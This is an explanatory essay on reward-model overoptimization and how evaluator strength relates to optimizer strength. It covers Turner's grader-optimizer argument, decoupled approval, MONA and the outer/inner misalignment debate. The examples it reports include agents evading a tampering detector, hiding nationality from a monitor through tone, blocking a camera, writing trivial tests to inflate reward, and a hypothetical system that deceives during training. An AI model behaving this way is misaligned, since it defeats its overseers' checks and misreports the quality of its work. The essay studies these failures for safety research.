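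The proof generator then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and assess it, and its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's grade and 0.24 to the quality of the assessment. A generator that writes a fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains the flaw and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. For a proof with minor errors, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. The generator still earns the most by writing a correct proof, but it no longer gains by overstating the quality of a flawed one.

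As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, so the verifier needed newly labelled proofs to train on. Shao and colleagues produced the labels by using more computation on each proof. The verifier wrote many independent analyses of the proof, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

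Running an unreliable verifier many times can make it reliable if its failures are mostly random. If a single analysis finds a certain error 20% of the time, the probability that 16 independent analyses all miss it is 2.8%, and for 64 it is less than one in a million. The labels from these repeated checks can then be used to train the next verifier to find the error more often in one attempt. This lets the verifier's training keep pace with the generator without a larger model or more human labels.

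Mathematicians who checked the final system's proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof, the opposite of what one would expect from a generator that had learned to exploit its verifier.

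The search behind these results took a lot of compute. Checking the first 64 proofs of a problem took 4,096 analyses, and each round of refinement could produce another 512 proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report results for the same generator with a frozen verifier, so their results don't show how much overoptimization the retraining prevented.

Repeated checking also cannot find an error that the verifier always misses. The labelling procedure would mark a proof containing that error as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, which suggests such errors were uncommon in the proofs they checked. A stronger generator could still produce more of them, so people would need to keep checking some labels as the system improves.

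## Changing how the two parts are joined

With early stopping, ensembles and retraining, the optimizer's objective is still the evaluator's score. Some alignment researchers think this is the real mistake. If they are right, a stronger evaluator only postpones the failure, and designers should change that objective or how the evaluator's feedback reaches the optimizer.

### An agent that aims for high grades

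In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent whose own aim is to make an evaluator's output as high as possible has a reason to look for inputs that fool the evaluator. He calls such an agent a grader-optimizer, and the design grader-optimization. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they train the actor until all it wants is high grades. Even though the training has worked, the actor doesn't care about diamonds. If one plan would really make a thousand diamonds and another would trick the grader into predicting a million, the actor prefers the second.

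Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares only about doing what she would rate as hard work, while the second cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. If he became far more intelligent, he might find some meaningless gesture that sends her rating into the millions. The second child can also misjudge a plan, and other people can deceive him, but he has no reason to look for his own mistakes, because they would only lead him to work less.

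Turner doubted that making the grader more capable than the actor would keep it secure. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he doubted that this holds when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody would manage it even with a reasonably smarter grader. He also didn't think simpler goals would help, because an actor that wants high grades for planting flowers has the same reason to cheat.

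Turner allowed some exceptions. No actor can fool a grader that gives full marks to one plan written in advance and zero to everything else, but designers can't use such a grader to find a plan they don't already have. The problem should also be mild if the actor has only a few possible actions. "No ratio of strengths is safe" is thus a forecast that Turner made confidently but did not prove, and it applies to capable actors with many options.

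He also stressed that his argument is about what a trained agent wants, and that developers can still use graders in training. If developers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the reward strengthens whatever thinking led it there, and the agent may come to want diamonds without wanting reward. Comparing a few plans and choosing the best doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer either. If a person thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he wants to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his sole aim was to find the plan he would rate most highly.

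### Values can be wrong too

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the alternative carries the same risk. Every such proposal uses information from people about what is good to influence which plans the AI selects. If that information gets slightly distorted on the way, strong optimization magnifies the distortion. A grader-optimizer then produces a plan that fools the grader, and the second child ends up with values that are not quite what his mother intended. He might value difficulty, for instance, and sign up for harder and harder courses while his grades collapse.

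The diamond-maker could go wrong in the same way, without trying to fool anybody. If its trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for it, the agent may end up wanting pictures. Rewarding thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks may produce an agent that fills the universe with quartz.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. An agent that lost one of them, such as a habit of adjusting plans to get a few more diamonds, would make fewer diamonds but would not turn against making them. He also argued that an agent's values direct its search for plans, so the search isn't aimed at the values' weak points. Shah had never claimed that values must be perfect. He worried about a wrong influence rather than a missing one. A preference for pictures, for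 example, would direct the search toward pictures.

Shah's other main reply was that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only robust enough that the actor it faces can't exploit its errors. He thought Turner was picturing a grader that sees only finished plans, such as an instruction to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, where only the actor knows what the sequence is for. A good grader would also see the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. Trainers who want to instill values need much of the same information, or they won't notice when the agent holds a picture up to the camera.

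Turner's position looks stronger once training is over. A grader-optimizer produces plans for as long as it runs, and its grader has to withstand all of them, including those the agent devises after becoming more capable. An agent with good values needs reliable feedback only during training. Shah thought this advantage was smaller than it seems, because an agent that grows more intelligent can also damage its own values, as some people would if they could edit their own brains. The agent would have to foresee and avoid such changes. A good grader would do something similar by rejecting any plan that greatly increased the actor's intelligence without improving the grader to match, in effect limiting how far the actor could outscale the grader.

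Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether grader-optimization is uniquely self-defeating. Turner objected that one part of the system tries to trick the other, which then has to spend effort defending itself, like the parts that work at cross purposes in *Embedded Agency*. Shah thought this describes any attempt to get an AI to do what people want. Suppose an agent that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities. It must decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and it will keep testing the limits of that concept as it looks for more efficient processes. Turner answered that this agent wants to avoid errors, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks them out. Shah questioned whether "error" is the right word in the second case, since a high grade is a success by the agent's own standard.

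In practice, Shah and Turner disagreed less than this suggests. Shah wanted a robust grader to oversee training. He wasn't proposing that anyone deliberately build a grader-optimizer, but he thought it would be acceptable if training produced a grader-optimizer for that grader. Turner expected existing proposals for better oversight to produce agents that care about things in the world, not about grades. But he thought researchers who kept thinking in terms of graders would waste time trying to make graders impossible to exploit. Shah thought better oversight would be valuable whichever kind of agent resulted.

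Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, commented that Turner was really criticizing simple, fixed graders that evaluate an enormous range of plans. In his view, a grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns, and it would work about as well if a few of them were wrong. Byrnes also thought that giving the agent its own values only hides the conflict, because the agent may see a clever way to make diamonds where its programmer sees an exploit of a badly learned concept. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that by "grader optimization" he meant only cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes.

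Shah's first reply seems right, and it means that instilling values does not avoid the problem of relative scale, because a policy that learns to exploit its reward model during training may acquire the wrong values. The advantage of Turner's approach is that the evaluator has to withstand optimization only for a limited period, while developers can still watch and correct it, rather than for the agent's whole working life.

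### Seeking errors and selecting them

Whether Turner's argument applies to existing systems depends on whether high scores are their goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers designs in which a helper system assists in training or checking a main system. It distinguishes the main system's ability to exploit the helper from its incentive to do so, and gives each a subjective rating.

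| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Source of behavior to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitator that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to cheat depends on computing power and on how much it knows about the helper. It might know only the general method of evaluation, or it might be able to submit queries or even read the helper's weights. Its incentive to cheat depends mostly on whether the helper's output is used as a training signal. A helper that only audits a finished model gives the model no direct reason to cheat, but some pressure to do so returns if developers adjust the training and try again whenever the model fails the audit.

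The essay adds that the process producing the main system can "try" to exploit the helper even if the main system doesn't. The adversary may be just gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This matters for both standard pairs because selection and motive can be in different places.

Best-of-n does not train the policy to fool the verifier, though earlier training may have done so. It only ranks the policy's samples by the verifier's score. It therefore favors samples that the verifier overrates, but does not make the policy produce more of them.

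An agent with good values would also select for some errors, because it has to estimate which plans serve those values. With a million equally good plans and independent normal errors, this optimizer's curse would make it overestimate the chosen plan by about 4.9 standard deviations on average. Turner accepted that the effect can't be avoided entirely, but expected it to be mild in an agent that considers a few sensible plans and avoids ideas likely to mislead it. Wei Dai was less reassured, commenting that people also consider a limited range of ideas and still fall for scams and destructive ideologies, including some they invented themselves. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does.

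Reinforcement learning also selects errors, since it makes an overrated answer more likely whatever the policy's motives. The policy could learn a habit, such as writing lists, or a general aim of pleasing the evaluator. Either would raise the proxy reward and eventually lower the gold reward, so the two can't be told apart from the curves of Gao and colleagues. Even the policy that learned to refuse requests and praise its own refusals, which fooled judges it had never trained against, may have learned only a habit that exploits a weakness many judges share.

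In principle, changing the evaluator would help distinguish a grader-optimizer from a policy that follows habits. Suppose developers tell a trained policy, without training it further, that its new evaluator overrates answers containing the word "notably". A policy with a habit of writing lists would keep writing lists, while a grader-optimizer would start using the word. The test isn't conclusive, because an obedient model might take the remark as a request.

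The difference affects how a system fails after training. A habit causes roughly the same damage as it did during training, at least on similar tasks, and a developer who finds it can train it away. A grader-optimizer could find new errors to exploit whenever it was given a new evaluator or became more capable. But selection alone can cause overoptimization, so ensuring that high scores are not a policy's goal would not prevent it.

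### Judging outcomes with the current evaluator

One way to change the connection is for the agent to judge predicted outcomes with its evaluator, instead of trying to get a high reading from it. Daniel Dewey described such agents in 2011, and Demski and Garrabrant call them observation-utility maximizers.

Suppose a cleaning robot can either clean the room, which its evaluator would score at 8, or leave the room dirty and rewire the evaluator to report 100. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that understood its situation would predict a reading of 100 from rewiring and choose that plan. An observation-utility agent uses its current evaluator to score the predicted result of rewiring, which is a dirty room with a rewired evaluator in it. The current evaluator might score that result at 1, so the robot cleans the room.

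This removes the incentive to tamper with the evaluator but doesn't correct the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator overrates a room with dirt swept under the rug, the robot will sweep the dirt under the rug. Turner's argument applies to this design too, since the first child in his story also runs imagined futures through a model of his mother's judgement. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent which learns its goals from people could still have a reason to change those people. For example, giving them a drug that made them care only about taking more of it would make their preferences very easy to satisfy.

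In the overoptimization experiments, performance declined even though the reward models and verifiers worked as designed and the policies never altered them. Protection against tampering therefore solves a different problem from the one Gao and colleagues measured, though the two problems may occur together in agents that act in the world.

### Getting feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that this prevents the agent from correcting false rewards. If a household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere will contradict it, so the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is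 false. They prove that without some assumption about which rewards might be false, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret below half the largest possible.

Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one situation while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the signals the agent receives there. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in room A and 1 in room B can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because either observation might be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report about both rooms in each room. If both reports give 0 for A and 1 for B, those rewards must be correct, because the reports could only both be false if both rooms were corrupt.

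The agent can learn the true reward for every situation if it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. If two might be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three will agree on the truth. These observations could come from a supervisor's behavior, stories about what people value, or occasional careful evaluations.

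The method works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. A reward model that overrates lists does so wherever the agent is, so a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues recognize that handling a supervisor's systematic misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a later design that applies the idea to single actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

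Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the actions the agent takes, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to press. Now suppose the action the agent takes and the action the supervisor rates are chosen independently, and the agent presses half the time. The button then adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to work, even if the supervisor doesn't know the button exists.

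Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The table gives results for one of the tasks. The two approval rows use policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
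| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. The agent learned to get past it by moving each block a little at a time, so this attempt to strengthen the evaluator failed. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, but most of the improvement came from rewarding each action by its approval alone, without counting later rewards. The remaining improvement came from decoupling.

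Uesato and colleagues describe the method as robust to relative scale, because its incentives do not depend on the supervisor recognizing new kinds of tampering. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, so it does not cover a more capable agent that could raise the ratings of particular actions. The method also needs the supervisor's judgement to be accurate. In the experiment, approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards, which a real supervisor would not have.

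### Planning only as far as the overseer can follow

The benefit of ignoring later rewards is central to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper whose senior author is Shah. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action partly for the rewards that follow it, so it can discover a plan in which one step prepares a deception and a later step collects the reward. MONA trains each action on two quantities only:

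MONA reward = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer bases its approval on how useful it expects the action to be later, without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps that look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The test-writing step earned reward if the tests were correct, even if they didn't cover the whole task. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the thorough ones. MONA favors neither because it counts only the 0.9 for the tests when training the test-writing step. In the experiment, ordinary training produced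 very simple tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. It rarely triggered the monitor, and it scored higher than a model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without it. Changing only the nationality on an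 application greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but left the MONA model's about the same.

In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a range of planning distances at which they succeeded without blocking the camera.

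The protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the approval by passing each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen copy. Even a better forecaster can weaken this protection. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high reward, and lead the overseer to unknowingly approve the deception.

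MONA also does not correct the evaluator's errors on single steps. In the programming task, the agent could still cheat in one step by hard-coding the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues say a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. By that definition, a complete answer scored by a reward model is a single step, and so is each candidate in best-of-n, so MONA would not change the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. It becomes relevant when agents act over many turns, and the designer then has to keep each step small enough for the evaluator to judge.

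MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would have had difficulty learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems, whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when developers could probably still detect and correct cheating.

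## Misspecified objective or failure of relative scale

When a policy learns to write answers that its reward model overrates, one explanation is that the reward model's scores were the wrong target. Another is that the optimizer was too strong for the evaluator it was paired with. These diagnoses may be compatible, because people who disagree about them mean different things by "the objective". All three positions have good arguments, and experiments can settle part of the dispute.

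### The case against the objective

Garrabrant tests robustness to scaling up by imagining that the system fully maximizes whatever it optimizes. For a learned evaluator, that means looking at the output with the highest score. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, this output has a true value of −5. Real reward models seem to fail the test too. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, cites an attack that searches token sequences and finds inputs that a top-ranked reward model scores highest but should reject.

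Changing the relative scale of the optimizer and evaluator does not fix a misspecified objective. A weaker optimizer leaves the objective just as bad and only fails to reach its maximum, so a designer who counts on this is relying on the system to perform poorly.

Marklund and colleagues give the most general version of the argument. They distinguish consequentialist objectives, which depend on the outcomes of actions, from deontological ones, which depend on the actions themselves, for example on how closely they match a person's. They prove that under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe, and they argue that the result applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce.

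In one example, a power company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it is, and one that acts at random is unlikely to do much harm, since even getting a change accepted takes skill. The danger comes from an agent capable enough to find an outcome that scores well but nobody wanted.

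However, almost any learned evaluator would fail the scaling-up test, so it can't distinguish a reward model that goes wrong after six samples from one that is still useful after 60,000. The highest-scoring output may also have nothing to do with the failure, because its score doesn't affect training if the policy never produces it.

### The case against the pairing

In the rare-flaw example, selecting with the evaluator improves results up to about 40 samples and ruins them at 1,000. The evaluator scores outputs the same way in both cases, so the decline must come from the optimizer. *No Free Checker* requires that a verifier used as a training reward or a runtime check have no wrongly scored region of inputs that a search can reach. Whether a verifier meets this requirement depends on the search as well as the verifier.

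A better evaluator also supports a stronger optimizer. Under the law Aouad and colleagues propose, each extra nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a set of competition math problems was about 3% higher. The choice of reward model made less than a 1% difference on programming tasks.

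These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one changes the relative scale of the policy and the reward model, but it also gives the policy a different function to maximize. Someone who blames the objective can say that the developers found a better one. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a shortage of information alone causes only a plateau, so a decline requires scores that are wrong in a harmful way. That makes the objective part of the explanation again.

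Marklund and colleagues' work supports both diagnoses, since they also show that an agent with the same kind of objective produces valuable outcomes when its capability is limited by the right amount.

### What would have prevented the failure

A natural way to find the cause of a failure is to ask what would have prevented it. A developer could avoid the harm from the rare flaw at 1,000 samples by drawing only about 40 samples or by scoring flawed outputs correctly. Either change is enough, because the failure requires both a flaw and enough samples to find it.

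Correcting the evaluator's scores gives an average true value of 2.29, compared with 1.27 for drawing fewer samples, but a partial correction helps less. If the developer can only make the flaw ten times rarer, the average at 1,000 samples is 1.60, which is not much better than drawing fewer samples. These comparisons help a developer decide which repair to make, but they don't establish whether the flaw or the number of samples was the real cause, because the failure required both.

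The same is true in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, compares runs from three starting conditions. In all three, the policy produced some "hacks" (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) from the beginning. In one condition, correctness fell throughout the run while acceptance rose. In another, both rose throughout. In the third, correctness began to fall only later. The policy therefore got worse only when the shift toward hacks outweighed the benefit of getting more answers accepted, not whenever hacks were present.

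### What counts as the objective

Rohin Shah has argued that researchers' intuitions about outer and inner misalignment are confused. He describes an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and gets a reward each time one is merged. Programmers check each pull request and merge it if it is useful, and they make no mistakes during training. After release, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. Shah's second scenario is the same, except that the system realized during training that it was being trained, and wrote useful pull requests to win people's trust while already planning the farms.

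Shah put these scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more detail, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the first can't be clearly outer misalignment.

He considers three ways to make the distinction precise:

- **By objectives.** The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes its behavior. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed ones.
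- **By generalization.** If the feedback during training was bad, the failure is outer. If the feedback was good but the system generalized badly from it, the failure is inner.
- **By root cause.** The failure is outer if incorrect rewards were its main cause, and inner if the main cause was the system's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others.

The first method doesn't settle the pull-request case, because the design objective could be either the usefulness of a change, as a programmer judges it, or the probability that a programmer merges it. The farms achieve the merge objective but not the usefulness objective.

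Richard Ngo offers several more definitions in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. The simplest applies to a policy that behaves competently but undesirably in a new setting. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give this behavior a high reward, and inner if it would give a low one. Ngo refines this by asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the behavior. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few of them would make a big difference, and inner if strong inductive biases would make the behavior hard to prevent with any rewards.

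Suppose a reward model overrates lists, and a policy trained against it answers almost every question with a list. The developers fitted the reward model to human judgments they had collected, so either those judgments or the reward model's scores could count as the objective.

| Classification | Objective is human judgment | Objective is the reward model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, by objectives | Inner: the policy departs from a sound objective | Outer: the policy achieves an unsound objective |
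| Shah, by generalization | Outer: the policy received bad feedback | Neither: every score was correct by definition |
| Shah, by root cause | Outer: incorrect scores caused the habit | Neither: there were no incorrect scores |
| Ngo, by reward in a new setting | Inner: people would rate the lists poorly | Outer: the reward model would rate them highly |
| Ngo, by the change in rewards needed | Outer: better scores would have prevented it | Outer: different scores would have prevented it |

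Only the last classification gives the same answer for both objectives. The second also gives different answers for different training runs. The reward model generalized badly from sound human judgments, which is an inner failure. The policy then received that model's scores as feedback, so its failure is outer.

Best-of-n is even harder to classify because it doesn't train the policy. Only the verifier is trained on the labels, so only the verifier can have had good or bad feedback.

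None of the five classifications depends on how hard the optimizer pushed. Ngo's refined version, for example, depends on how much the rewards would have to change to prevent the failure, but not on how much the number of steps or samples would have to fall. By that test, the rare flaw is clearly an outer failure, even though a smaller n would also have worked, because the developer only has to correct the scores of one output in 1,000.

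Some alignment researchers include the optimizer in the definition of a well-specified objective. They consider a source of reward good enough if outcomes would be good when a particular system, with its actual abilities, maximized that reward. By this definition, the evaluator in the rare-flaw example is well specified for a system that draws 40 samples but misspecified for one that draws 1,000. "The objective was misspecified" and "the optimizer was too strong for the evaluator" then describe the same fact.

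Shah accepts that some failures fit the categories cleanly, but he recommends using the categories to plan a safe system rather than to sort failures. The designers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and search for situations in which the system still behaves badly. When a reward model is overoptimized, the second step has failed, but only for some answers. Finding out which answers those are and whether the policy can reach them is more useful than choosing a label.

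### From intent to labels to evaluator

An evaluator's score can differ from what people want because the labels don't reflect people's intent or because the evaluator doesn't reproduce the labels. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments capture only the gap between evaluator and labels, since the gold model that produced the labels also defined true quality. As an example of the gap between labels and intent, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted those people's choices would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

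More comparisons or a larger reward model can narrow the gap between the evaluator and the labels, so the relative-scale diagnosis fits that gap well. Neither can narrow the gap between the labels and the intent. If a million labelers make the same mistake as a thousand, a reward model trained on the larger dataset learns the mistake more accurately.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both gaps. They used stronger models to catch the training judge's errors in applying the checklist, or rubric. To find faults in the rubric itself, they compared strong judges that used it with strong judges that rated the answer as a whole.

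The weak training judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one. Both made nearly the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements or crediting something the answer merely implied.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without a rubric are also models and may have their own biases, but the result is what we would expect if strengthening the evaluator closes only one of the gaps.

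In an earlier case, the labels were accurate but did not capture what the researchers intended. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users who expressed slight displeasure to seek therapy. To collect harmlessness data, the researchers had asked people to choose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but not what an excellent response to a difficult request would look like, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped much.

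However, the gap between labels and intent depends partly on relative scale. Labellers are evaluators with limited time and knowledge. If a policy gets better at writing persuasive but wrong answers, labellers may approve more of them, which widens the gap even if the labellers and their instructions stay the same.

### Scaling both parts together

Scaling up the optimizer and evaluator together should stop the failure from getting worse if their relative scale is the cause, but the failure should persist or grow if the cause is a misspecified objective.

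The rare-flaw example could be either a failure of relative scale or a misspecified objective. Suppose that whenever the developer draws ten times as many samples, a better evaluator makes the flaw ten times rarer. If the developer starts with 100 samples and one flawed output in 1,000, the average true value rises from 1.13 to 1.60 after one such step and to 1.99 after two. But if the evaluator overrates the flaw because the human labelers did, an evaluator that predicts their labels more accurately would copy the mistake, and the average at 1,000 samples would still be −2.32.

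Nobody seems to have run a clean version of this experiment, partly because "both parts together" could refer to parameters, data or computation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* comes close because, as Gao and colleagues note, it increased the sizes of the policy and the reward model together. Its reward models still became less reliable at high scores, which the paper attributed to a lack of data about such good answers.

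To test this, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies against reward models trained on different sets of comparisons. One set, of about 44,000 comparisons, came mostly from early models. The other was an even mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of answers selected by best-of-n, and comparisons of answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The models and datasets were the same size in both runs, so the improvement came from having data about the kind of answers the optimizer produces.

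Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of the same size. They rated its stories on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players, with a larger model deciding each comparison. When the judge reasoned before answering, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run, so equal size did not prevent a decline. A policy whose judge had received no special training finished higher, at 542. In a separate set of ratings that covered all their runs, a policy trained against a same-sized judge that answered directly did not peak until step 420 of about 460.

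Raychev and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type. With judges that answered directly, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. This suggests that enlarging both the policy and the judge raises the quality a policy can reach. It does not show whether the later decline would disappear, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as predictions.

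### Enlarging only the policy

Another test is to make the policy larger while leaving the evaluator and its errors unchanged. If the ratio of policy size to evaluator size matters, the larger policy should get worse sooner, or by more, than the smaller one.

The evidence for a failure of relative scale is weak. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence mattered far more than policy size, and *SpecBench* found less exploitation by stronger coding models. Larger policies did peak earlier with Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, but not with the other judges.

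In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report what looks like better evidence for relative scale. They trained policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. During training, rewards kept rising after performance on most reasoning tasks had levelled off. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models may be responsible.

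But the larger policies still improved, only by less. A larger policy starts out better, so it has less to gain even from an evaluator that makes no harmful mistakes. Hou and colleagues found that increasing the reward model from 9 billion to 32 billion parameters generally improved reasoning, but the smaller reward model did better on a test of general preferences in Chinese.

This kind of experiment also has a hard-to-remove flaw, which is that the evaluator's error can change with the policy even if the evaluator's weights are fixed, because different policies write different answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong answers when stronger policies write them. To isolate the ratio, an experimenter would have to measure the evaluator's error on each policy's outputs, or build an evaluator whose errors are known for every possible output.

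These results count against the idea that an optimizer becomes dangerous when it has many more parameters than its evaluator. "Scale" could instead mean the pressure on the evaluator compared with its accuracy under that pressure, and the results are compatible with that version. It fits the effect of KL divergence well, but the misspecification diagnosis does too, since more pressure takes the policy closer to a bad maximum.

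### Tasks with an exact goal

A third test uses tasks whose goal is completely specified. If the system still fails, the designers' choice of goal can't be the reason. In games, the rules define winning exactly, yet search can make play worse and KataGo can lose to a weak attacker. An inaccurate estimate of progress toward the right goal is therefore enough to cause this kind of failure, even without a misspecified goal.

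Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, created a similar test for language models. Their models explained decisions made by sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. An explanation cites features of the situation, such as the tool the agent is trying to use or the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can check every one and determine exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high if the explanation cites those features and few others.

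A 4-billion-parameter model trained for 150 steps against the exact reward improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new sets of rules. The researchers then repeated the training with flawed verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so a model could always pass by citing everything. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites those three and five others gets full marks for sufficiency but only about 0.55 under the exact reward.

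The policy learned to exploit this weakness, and the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Another verifier that checked the explanation for the right features but ignored extra ones had a similar effect. A verifier that couldn't distinguish between certain closely related features did no harm. Random errors in reading the explanations weakened the training without producing the same padding.

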